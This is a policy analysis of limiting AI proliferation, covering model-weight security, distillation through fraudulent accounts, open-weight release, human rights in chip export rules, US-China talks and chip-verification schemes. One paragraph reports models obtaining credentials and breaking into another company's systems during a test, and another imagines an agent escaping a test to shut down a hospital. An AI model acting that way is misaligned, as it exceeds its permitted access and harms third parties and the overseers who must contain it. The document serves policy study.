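Filters and account checks are useless against someone who has the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of security, each based on the attackers it should stop. The resources in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
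| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

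Most terrorist groups would struggle to get past level 3 security. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted protections meant to keep out most thieves, including criminal gangs and terrorist organisations, but not a state that specifically targeted the company. No leading developer appears to have shown publicly, with an independent audit, that it could stop such a state. A frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a government might consider a copy a bargain at $10 million. Iran and Russia would gain more from a copy than China would, because China already has strong models, but Iran and Russia would still need chips to run it for many users.

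Developers have also misjudged how well they had isolated their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had obtained passwords and other credentials and broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test with reduced safeguards in an environment OpenAI had believed was sealed off. Nobody stole weights, but Woodward and Rogoyski use the incident to argue that rules about releasing models to the public neglect what happens inside the developer.

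Rozenshtein warns that restricting access to model weights by nationality would lock out foreign researchers whom American developers need, including some who could fix the flaws that worry the government. Barnett and colleagues note that training methods need protection too. A rival who learns a better method can train a new model without stealing an existing one.

Distillation can be done through user accounts, without a break-in or a disloyal employee. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A company that checked each account separately could easily miss such a campaign, so it has to compare accounts for shared payment details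 or suspiciously similar questions.

DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its research on the R1 model. The company said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but that the underlying model had learned from web pages, which may include text written by AI. That reply concerned one model and does not settle Anthropic's later claims about accounts. Those claims also do not show how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic competes with all three developers, and only it can see the full records.

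Stricter account limits could slow distillation, but they would also inconvenience researchers and businesses that have legitimate reasons to send very many requests. Armed groups would benefit from distillation only later, if the developer that used it published the new model's weights.

### What can be done about published weights

In June 2026 the US government could cut off access to Fable within hours because Anthropic held the only authorised copies. If the company had published the weights, Lutnick's letter would have had no effect, because a developer cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded. Users can also remove a published model's safeguards.

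Publication still has large benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to a company abroad. Small businesses save money, and researchers can examine how a model works instead of relying on its developer's account. Openness also limits the power of the few companies and governments that control the strongest closed models. CEPA observes that no country can suddenly ban the use of a model that people already have. The practical value of this became clear in June, when customers around the world lost access to Fable overnight.

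Most of these benefits do not require the most dangerous abilities. A model can summarise medical records without being able to hack a power company. Developers could therefore test a model before publication and withhold it only if it crossed an agreed threshold. The tests should measure what the model can do without its safeguards, since some users will remove them. They should also cover more than hacking and biology. In the benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, models refused most requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security, which includes hiding a plot from the authorities.

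American and British officials tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, which shows that such tests are possible despite the rivalry with China. But they had no power to delay publication, and only Beijing could have stopped a Chinese company. China has had its own pre-release checks since 2023, and *Compliance Week* argues that China would have to add little to them to cover the dangers that worry Washington. At present, much of the checking concerns political content.

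Woodward and Rogoyski cite analysts who think China could restrict future open-weight models, for example after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Countries that had adopted these models to escape dependence on the United States would keep the old versions but might not get new ones.

Once a model's weights are published, access can be controlled only through the companies that host the model for others. Fishman wants these companies to build teams that look for abuse, as the leading closed developers have done. He accepts that terrorists could still run models on their own equipment, but expects the monitoring to slow them down. It would work best for very large models, which few people can run at home. It would not cover people who run small models on laptops, or governments with their own data centres.

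Fishman also proposes changes to American criminal law. Deliberately adapting a model to aid violence would count as premeditation, and doing so for a designated terrorist organisation would count as material support for terrorism. Anyone who used a model to select victims by a protected characteristic, such as race, could face hate-crime charges and a longer sentence. He does not want to make the original developers more liable.

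Such a law could help prosecutors act before an attack, if they found the adapted model and evidence of what it was for. It would do little to deter an attacker who expects to die, or a fighter in a camp in Nigeria whom American police can't reach. It might also miss the more common case, in which somebody with no violent purpose strips a model of its safeguards and publishes it, and a terrorist downloads it without adapting anything. Prosecutors could charge the terrorist with planning an attack, but existing law already allows that.

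Since Kimi K3 appeared in July, American policymakers have discussed a broader restriction on Chinese open-weight models in general. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites a Nikkei Asia report in which a source at a Chinese laboratory suggests that lawmakers might make it illegal to download or use these models. According to the report, removing them from the internet would be difficult. Nvidia opposes restrictions on open-weight models and has a commercial reason to do so, since businesses that run them need chips.

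An American ban on downloading Chinese models would probably reduce their use by law-abiding American companies, many of which chose them because they are cheap. That might protect the companies if a model had hidden flaws. The ban would do little to prevent terrorism, because somebody planning a murder will not be deterred by a rule about downloads, and users in other countries would be free to ignore it. It also would not take anything from the Chinese state.

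### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried before to stop the spread of software that anyone could copy. In the 1990s it classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, fearing that adversaries would use it to hide their communications. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared free software, and companies complained that they were losing customers abroad. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, had its source code printed as a book because the export rules did not cover books. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

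Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem with open-weight models, which also cost almost nothing to copy. The comparison is a strong argument against trying to recall or outlaw a model after publication. They add that skilled people can take their knowledge to another country, as cryptographers could, so controlling the files does not stop the expertise behind them from spreading.

The history of encryption is a weaker argument against controls imposed before a model's weights are published. A good programmer in the 1990s could write an encryption program on an ordinary computer from a published description. A description is not enough to reproduce a frontier model without its weights, and training new ones takes a data centre. Governments therefore have only a handful of developers to deal with, at least until training becomes much cheaper. Encryption also mainly protects its users, and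 online shopping and banking came to depend on it. A model that can break into computers has defensive uses too, but releasing it a few months early could do much more harm.

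## Whether human rights decide who is denied

American chip rules sort buyers mainly by whether their government is a rival of the United States and whether the chips might end up in China. A company in Singapore now needs American permission to import advanced AI chips, while the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) do not, even though Freedom House rates Singapore's freedom at 48 out of 100 and the UAE's at 18. A government's human rights record also counts, but mostly under older laws on police equipment and through a blacklist of individual companies.

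### The arms-embargo list

The strictest chip controls apply to countries in Country Group D:5. BIS copies this group from the State Department's list of countries under American arms embargoes, so nobody drew it up with AI in mind.

The United States put countries on the list for different reasons. It suspended arms sales to China after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and Congress soon wrote the ban into law. Washington added Russia in 2021 after concluding that Russian agents had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. Iran is on the list because the United States considers it a state sponsor of terrorism. Lebanon has long been on the list mainly because of the armed groups on its territory.

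Human rights concerns therefore helped put China on the list, but that was more than 30 years before the chip controls. The law lets a president lift the ban if China has made progress on political reform, or simply if lifting it is in the national interest. When BIS restricted chips in 2022, it gave China's military modernisation as the main reason, though it also mentioned AI surveillance that disregards basic rights.

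Most countries in D:5 have very low Freedom House scores, so the list overlaps a good deal with one a human-rights organisation might draw up. But it leaves out some of the worst cases, such as Turkmenistan, which scores 1, and Saudi Arabia, which scores 9.

The Gulf monarchies came under BIS's chip controls because of China, and their treatment of dissidents had little to do with it. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Significant New Controls On Advanced Semiconductors* (2023) counts 24 countries that BIS added in October 2023 through two country groups, D:1 and D:4, because it worried that chips would be diverted from them. The 24 include Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Egypt. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that BIS had seen Chinese companies using third countries to get restricted goods.

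### Police equipment and blacklisted companies

American export law contains a human-rights test, which is strictest for "crime control" goods such as restraints and fingerprint equipment. Since the 1970s, Congress has barred export licences for these goods to any government with a consistent pattern of gross human-rights violations, unless the president certifies extraordinary circumstances. In October 2020, BIS told its officials to consider human rights when reviewing licence applications for nearly all controlled goods, including chips.

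Officials can use this test only when a sale requires a licence, and even then they weigh it against other aims. An official reviewing a sale of 1,000 chips to the Saudi interior ministry would have to consider the risk of repression, but would start from a presumption of approval. BIS does not routinely publish how many applications it refuses on human-rights grounds, so outsiders cannot tell how often the test changes a decision.

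The Entity List leaves a clearer record. It is a public blacklist of companies, agencies and other bodies that need a licence to receive American goods. A committee of several government departments can add a body if it has reasonable cause to believe the body is acting against American national security or foreign policy, and BIS treats protecting human rights as part of foreign policy.

In October 2019 BIS used this power against 28 Chinese bodies over the mass detention and surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Twenty were police and government agencies, and eight were companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face-recognition company SenseTime. Four more rounds by July 2021 brought the Xinjiang total to nearly 70, some of them listed for forced labour. Most other names on the list are there because of weapons, military supply or sanctions evasion.

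BIS has occasionally listed companies from friendly countries for similar reasons. In November 2021 it added two Israeli spyware makers, NSO Group and Candiru, because governments had used their products against journalists and activists. In February 2024 it added Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment Egypt had used to block websites and monitor its citizens. Sandvine promised to leave dozens of countries, and BIS removed it from the list that October.

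Sandvine's case suggests that a listing can change a company's behaviour, at least if the company needs American technology and has customers elsewhere. Hikvision and SenseTime stayed in business after they were listed, helped by a large home market. These listings also punish sellers more than buyers. Researchers have named Saudi Arabia and the UAE as apparent users of NSO's spyware, but neither country lost access to chips because of it.

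### A European test for surveillance goods

The European Union considers more directly how a buyer will use what it buys. Regulation 2021/821, its law on exports of dual-use goods, has a special test for cyber-surveillance items, defined as goods specially designed to monitor people covertly through information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence for such an item, even if it is on no control list, once the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal that the buyer plans such a use, the exporter must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

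A Belgian company selling software that secretly intercepts phone calls clearly falls under this test. A company selling a rack of AI chips probably does not, because nobody designed the chips specially for surveillance. The same goes for a general-purpose language model, even though a secret police force could use it to read transcripts of the calls. European Commission guidance of October 2024 accepts that some face-recognition systems could qualify. The definition fits the products the surveillance industry sold ten years ago better than systems a police force builds itself from general-purpose parts.

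The Commission must publish yearly figures on applications and decisions for cyber-surveillance goods, but a count of refusals would still be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that the law deters companies from proposing bad sales, or that officials rarely refuse them.

International agreements add little. The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021, and about two dozen governments later endorsed its code of conduct. They promised to consider human rights when they license goods that could be used for repression. The code is voluntary and lists no buyers that all these governments have agreed to refuse.

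The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, has more practical influence because its members copy its lists into their own laws. Because its purpose is to prevent build-ups of weapons that could destabilise a region, members judge a dual-use item largely by its importance to military capability. They have no common test of whether a buyer would use it for repression. They have added some surveillance products to the lists, such as tools for breaking into computers, but each government decides whom to license.

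Adding a human-rights test to Wassenaar would require the agreement of every member, including Russia. BIS already leaves Russia out of the favourable group it reserves for Wassenaar members. China is not a member, so a new test would not bind it.

### Freedom scores and chip licences

The table compares current scores from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories* with the American rules on advanced chips after November 2026. The licensing policies for most countries come from A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and the policy for Singapore and Brazil comes from Asianet Newsable. In all of these countries, a data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies may need a separate licence.

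| Country | Score out of 100 | American treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| China | 9 | Presumption of denial, but case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips |
| Saudi Arabia | 9 | Licence needed, presumption of approval |
| Russia | 12 | Presumption of denial |
| UAE | 18 | No licence for the government and named companies; presumption of approval for others |
| Tanzania | 28 | No licence for the country as a whole |
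| Singapore | 48 | Licence needed, case-by-case review; American companies exempt |
| India | 62 | No licence for the country as a whole |
| Brazil | 73 | Licence needed, case-by-case review; American companies exempt |

China and Saudi Arabia have the same score but very different access. Brazil has the highest score, but a Brazilian company is in a weaker position than a Saudi one because BIS starts by assuming it will approve the Saudi company's application.

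Recent rule changes have not followed countries' scores either. In 2026 the United States eased direct chip sales to China and the UAE, whose scores had not changed, and tightened the rules for Brazil, whose score had gone up. BIS will judge applications for Brazil, Singapore and the other three newly restricted countries by how well each controls its exports and cooperates with American enforcement. It also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. A government can therefore improve its position by policing data centres. Malaysia has begun to do this, and its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports.

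Eight selected countries are enough to show that freedom does not determine access, but not that the two are unrelated. Norway and Finland, which score 99 and 100, can buy chips without a country-wide licence, as can most other very free countries. Most of these countries are also US allies, so the pattern would look much the same if BIS considered only alliances. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are more informative because they are US partners with very low scores.

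### The UAE as a test case

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the group its rules treat most favorably. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register, cites the UAE's improved controls on sensitive trade, its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and its cooperation against Iran and allied groups such as Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It does not discuss human rights.

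Press reports described the change as an end to licensing. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects them: many goods remain controlled, and the rule makes more exceptions available to recipients that BIS has approved. For advanced chips, these recipients are:

- all government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces;
- two Emirati AI companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
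- eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries.

Approval of the UAE government does not cover state-owned companies or contractors, and every end user of a licence-free shipment must have approval. G42's approval expires on 6 April 2027, and BIS expects the company to have become American by then or to apply again. BIS also keeps an export officer in the UAE, and its bans on particular uses still apply. Legal 500 notes that the November rule on rented computing power also covers the UAE, so G42 cannot freely rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies.

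These conditions deal with diversion, so they would help BIS discover that a server had gone to Shenzhen, but not that Emirati police were using one in Abu Dhabi to search private messages for critics. The UAE has a record of such surveillance. In 2016, the human-rights activist Ahmed Mansoor found NSO's spyware aimed at his phone. The authorities arrested him the following year, and courts have since given him long prison sentences. G42's formal separation from the government is little reassurance, because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother.

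The July rule may weaken the older human-rights test. It makes the Emirati government eligible to receive some crime-control goods under a licence exception, although general limits on exceptions may rule out many of those goods. Where the exception applies, exporters do not apply for a licence, so no official considers whether the police will misuse the goods.

The most serious allegation against the UAE is that it sent weapons through Chad to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) in Sudan, which later carried out the killings in El Fasher. A United Nations panel of experts called the allegation credible in January 2024. The UAE denies arming either side and says its flights carried aid. Sudan took the UAE to the International Court of Justice in 2025, but the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the allegation was true.

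In January 2025 the US State Department determined that members of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces had committed genocide, and the Treasury sanctioned seven companies in the UAE that it linked to the force. Eighteen months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed the Emirati armed forces to receive chips without a licence.

The Sudan allegation is about weapons and money, and no public evidence shows that American AI chips helped the RSF. A test based only on how a buyer would use the chips might therefore allow the sale. A test of the buyer's general conduct would probably require officials to investigate first, because a government that secretly armed the RSF could also share what it learned from AI, such as the location of a rival's troops. The choice between these two tests matters more here than the UAE's exact freedom score. It also affects armed groups, because export controls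 on states cannot reach the RSF directly but could put pressure on a government that supplied it.

Supporters of the sales argue that refusing the Gulf states would push them towards China. They can point to G42, which removed Huawei equipment and sold its holdings in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. A company that depends on American chips has to keep satisfying BIS if it wants the next generation of them. If Huawei supplied the data centres instead, the United States would have less influence and would know less about who used them.

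This is a good argument for having some conditions, but it does not show that the present ones are the best available. A political prisoner in Abu Dhabi is no better off if the state searches his messages with American chips instead of Chinese ones. Huawei's AI chips are still scarce, so for now the UAE cannot easily replace Nvidia, and the United States could probably ask for more than it does, such as regular audits of how the security services use the chips. Washington's influence would shrink if Huawei's production caught up.

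The United States has treated Saudi Arabia similarly, but with fewer privileges. American intelligence agencies concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman approved the 2018 operation in which Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, which he denies ordering. In November 2025, the day after the prince visited the White House, the Commerce Department authorised sales to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and to G42. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Unlike the UAE, Saudi Arabia is not in group A:5, so its buyers still need licences.

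### Who gets to judge

All this supports a common objection to denying AI to governments that "care less about human life", namely that the countries that produce AI decide which governments those are, and do so in their own interest. Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and almost all other countries "dependent states", and they describe access to the strongest models as a privilege that a producer can withdraw within days, regardless of its alliances.

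The United States is also open to criticism by its own standards. Its score fell 3 points in the latest Freedom House report and has fallen 12 since 2005, more than that of any other country still rated Free except Nauru and Bulgaria. Critics of American policy also point to how US partners fight their wars, including Israel's use of Lavender and other AI targeting systems in Gaza. The Israeli military has said that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that officers choose the targets.

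BIS exempts Israel, along with other close partners, from the country-wide licence requirement for advanced chips. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule because of the country group Israel is in. This inconveniences them but is unrelated to Israel's conduct in war.

A Palestinian or Sudanese reader could reasonably conclude that American officials notice abuses mainly when rivals commit them. The controls on China may still benefit Uyghurs by making chips scarce, whatever Washington's motives are. But this apparent selectivity makes it harder to persuade other countries that the controls protect human life in general, and a country that sees them as economic rivalry has less reason to enforce them.

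Singapore avoided the question of values when it responded to its new status. In The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, two ministries call the country a "trusted international business hub", promise to act against lawbreakers and say they are exploring "trusted access" for local companies. This was sensible, because BIS had objected to diversion, so improving freedom of assembly would not have helped.

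Published criteria that applied to every country would answer part of the objection. Freedom House already scores all countries by one method, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it has marked down the United States too. If BIS refused chips to every country that scored below 20 points, it would currently bar 35 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, but also Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt.

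Such a cut-off would be hard to manipulate in favour of friendly governments, but it would be crude. The UAE would miss it by two points, and those points depend partly on analysts' judgement. The rule would deny chips to a hospital in Cairo as well as to the secret police. It would also not cover a government that treats its own citizens well but kills civilians abroad.

Under a better test, officials would ask the same questions about every government buyer. They could ask whether the police will use the system to identify peaceful protesters, whether an independent court can stop them, and whether the buyer has passed weapons to forces that massacre civilians. They could publish the answers and let refused buyers appeal. Allies would sometimes fail, and if none ever did, outsiders could see that the test was a pretence. The European test comes closest, although it covers only specialised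 surveillance goods and exempts most sales between EU members.

The supplier's own government would still make the decisions, and export law would not restrict what that government did with AI at home. Companies can restrict how their products are used where governments do not. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence that supported parts of a report in *The Guardian* about mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so it could enforce them without judging Israel as a whole. But it acted only after journalists had exposed the surveillance, and the unit could look for another supplier.

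## Agreements between states and preparation for wider access

American officials can refuse a licence to export chips and an American company can close an account, but neither can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights. Only the Chinese government could do that, which gives the US government a reason to negotiate with it. The alternative is to assume that capable models will eventually reach almost everyone, and to prepare before they do.

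### A shared interest against terrorists

When two rivals agree to limit their own weapons, each has to worry that the other will cheat and get ahead. An agreement to keep a weapon from terrorists carries less of that risk, because neither rival gives up anything it could use against the other. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s while they were aiming thousands of warheads at each other.

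In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China for the United States, said he wanted a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He added that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead.

The United States and China share this interest, but China would give up more under an agreement to withhold dangerous weights. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models and win foreign users by doing so, while the strongest American models are already closed. States and non-state actors are also hard to separate in hacking, where the same person may work for an intelligence service during the day and a criminal gang at night.

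### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Bessent met Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, the White House announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "super intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI".

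Neither statement defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that by mid-November the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists much the same gaps, including how quickly a government must report and what happens if it doesn't.

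A working channel between Washington and Beijing would be most useful after an accident. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital in Chengdu, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it was not an attack. This might prevent retaliation, but it would not stop terrorists from getting the model. To do that, the two governments would have to share warnings about dangerous models and customers, or agree on what developers may publish.

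The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

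Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI during the trip. China objected to the American rule on rented computing power, which BIS had released three days before the meeting. The next formal round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but no results appear to be public yet. So far the dialogue has produced a promise of a channel and a spoken understanding about military AI, but no published commitment to keep models from armed groups. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

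### How the nuclear treaty works

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep theirs but promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members give up the bomb and accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with American and Soviet promises to protect allies that might otherwise have built their own.

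Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work much like accountants. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. It should then have 105 kg, so if the inspectors measure 104 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. That may be only a measurement error, and it is well below the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. But a very large plant might handle 8,000 kg a year, and an error of 1% would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and laboratory samples.

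This system has worked better at declared sites than at hidden ones. In 1992 inspectors found that samples from North Korea did not match the plutonium history it had declared, but they could not force the country to comply. North Korea later announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. In Iraq, inspectors visited the declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

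AI resembles nuclear technology in some of these respects and differs sharply in others:

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
| Making a second one | Takes as much material as the first | Copying a file costs almost nothing |
| Civilian users | Power companies, hospitals, laboratories | Hundreds of millions of people |
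| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of material | Chips, but not copies of a model |
| Amount needed over time | Changes slowly | Falls at least threefold a year |

The last row causes trouble for any treaty with a fixed limit. Eight kilograms of plutonium will still be dangerous in 2040, but the computation needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Suppose a treaty covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, then after five years the limit would have to be far lower to cover the same ability:

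10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³

A cluster of 750 H100s could do that much computation in about 16 days. Inspectors would have to either watch thousands of ordinary data centres or accept that the treaty only delays the spread of each ability.

The NPT's bargain is also hard to copy. Countries without AI chips of their own would want a dependable supply in return for accepting inspections, but they might not believe an American promise of access after the United States cut off even its allies from Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

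### Two proposals for denying AI

Belfield proposes that countries regulate their frontier AI developers in exchange for access to advanced chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would check whether each country does this properly. It would also share the benefits of AI, as the IAEA does with nuclear technology. Under a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips.

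Belfield would build the agreement in stages. Each chip would first get a unique number in an international registry. Auditors would then follow chips from owner to owner and make random checks, and later chips would contain hardware to help with verification. The agreement would enforce the agency's safety rules only after these steps.

Belfield suggests that domestic regulators could block the release of any model that failed independent safety tests, which is the part of the proposal most useful against armed groups. If China joined and applied this rule to open-weight models, terrorists would have fewer dangerous models to download. But the proposal's main incentive for joining is access to chips, which gets weaker as China makes more of its own. The United States would also have to sell its best chips to a certified rival, which it currently refuses to do.

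Certification would do little to protect people living under repressive governments. An autocracy could test its models carefully for biological and hacking risks, protect the weights from theft and still use the models to find dissidents. It could qualify for chips unless the agency also examined human rights. Many governments would probably refuse to join an agency that examined them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies less on a new organisation. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect great powers to deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI, partly by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. While this rivalry continues, they want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, as governments already try to do with nuclear, chemical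 and biological weapons.

One plan for keeping advanced AI from repressive states and terrorist groups has three parts. Governments would track advanced chips as they track nuclear material, so that officials know where each chip is. Developers would guard the weights of their most capable models against theft. They would also build safeguards into the models and check who is using the most dangerous functions.

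Each government could begin this work at home without trusting the other. Published weights are again a weakness, because protection against theft does not cover them. The plan could also fail if its two halves conflict, since a government that expects a rival to sabotage its data centres has good reason to hide where its chips are.

### A model for duties concerning armed groups

The UN Security Council already requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It adopted Resolution 1540 unanimously in April 2004, two months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan publicly confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution binds every UN member, including those that never signed the treaties on these weapons.

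States may not help non-state actors obtain these weapons. They must make it a crime for such actors to make, acquire or use the weapons, or to try to. They must also protect dangerous materials and control their borders and exports. A non-state actor is any person or body acting without a state's lawful authority, so the definition covers a lone attacker as well as an organisation like Boko Haram.

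A similar resolution on AI could require every government to:

- ban anyone from knowingly supplying AI help for a terrorist attack;
- make developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities before publishing them;
- set a minimum level of security for the weights of closed models;
- make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders and customers.

China and the United States could both accept these duties without limiting their own armies, and Russia, which also has a veto, voted for Resolution 1540. A ban on state help would also apply to a government that gave a militia AI tools for an attack. Deciding what to ban would be difficult because a model that can help plan an attack also has ordinary, lawful uses, whereas hardly anyone has a lawful reason to own a nerve agent. The duties would have to cover particular abilities and intentions, which are harder to define than a list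 of chemicals.

Resolution 1540 also shows how slowly such duties take effect. It requires "appropriate effective" laws but does not define that phrase. Countries with few lawyers or customs officers have struggled to pass and enforce the laws. A committee collects reports from governments but cannot punish a state that ignores its duties. For AI, one such state might be enough to undermine an agreement, because people everywhere could download a model that a company published there.

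### What inspectors could verify

Verification works best for large collections of hardware. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, check them against a registry and look at the electricity bill. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip being used for a secret training run cannot solve the puzzle in time. The auditor then learns that the chip is in use, but not what it is being used for.

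Chips that could prove more than this would need a protected processor beside the main one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes such a system and how rivals might trust it. If neither side trusted the other's processor, each could supply one, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. But both sides would still have to trust the case around the processors, and Aarne and Petrie think existing protection against tampering may not be good enough.

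They also suggest taking a random sample of new devices apart to look for tampering. If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and a cheat has altered *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. It rises quickly with the size of the fraud:

| Altered devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 20, enough memory to run Kimi K3 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

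A state that altered thousands of devices for a secret training run would almost certainly get caught, but a terrorist group that needed only 20 would almost certainly not. In practice, the group would not bother to alter devices, because it could rent ordinary chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors would probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power. They also warn that a single compromised device might be enough to get a powerful model out of the system.

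Some promises can't be verified by counting equipment. A missile looks the same whether an officer or a computer chose the target, so the understanding reached in Shenzhen depends on trust unless each side lets the other examine its command systems, which neither is likely to do. The registry might show that an interior ministry has 1,000 chips, but not whether it uses them to process pensions or read people's messages. To find that out, somebody would need access to the ministry's records or an insider willing to talk.

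### Using the delay

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that trying to stop the spread is a mistake. As an AI ability gets cheaper, she says, the controls needed to contain it grow more intrusive, until governments have to watch what people do on ordinary computers. She proposes using the period before an ability becomes widespread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare for its misuse.

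*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case and sorts the preparations into those that make harmful use less likely, those that stop it from doing damage, and those that limit the consequences. For an attack on a hospital's computers, these might be a law that deters hackers, a software patch that keeps them out, and paper records that let doctors keep working. Bernardi and colleagues do not reject limits on the models themselves, but expect them to become less practical as more developers reach the same level of capability.

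Suppose that on 1 January a closed model becomes able to find serious flaws in common software, and its developer immediately tells the companies that make the software. If open-weight models match it four to seven months later, in line with recent estimates of the lag, the companies have until some time between 1 May and 1 August to fix the flaws before anyone can use the ability.

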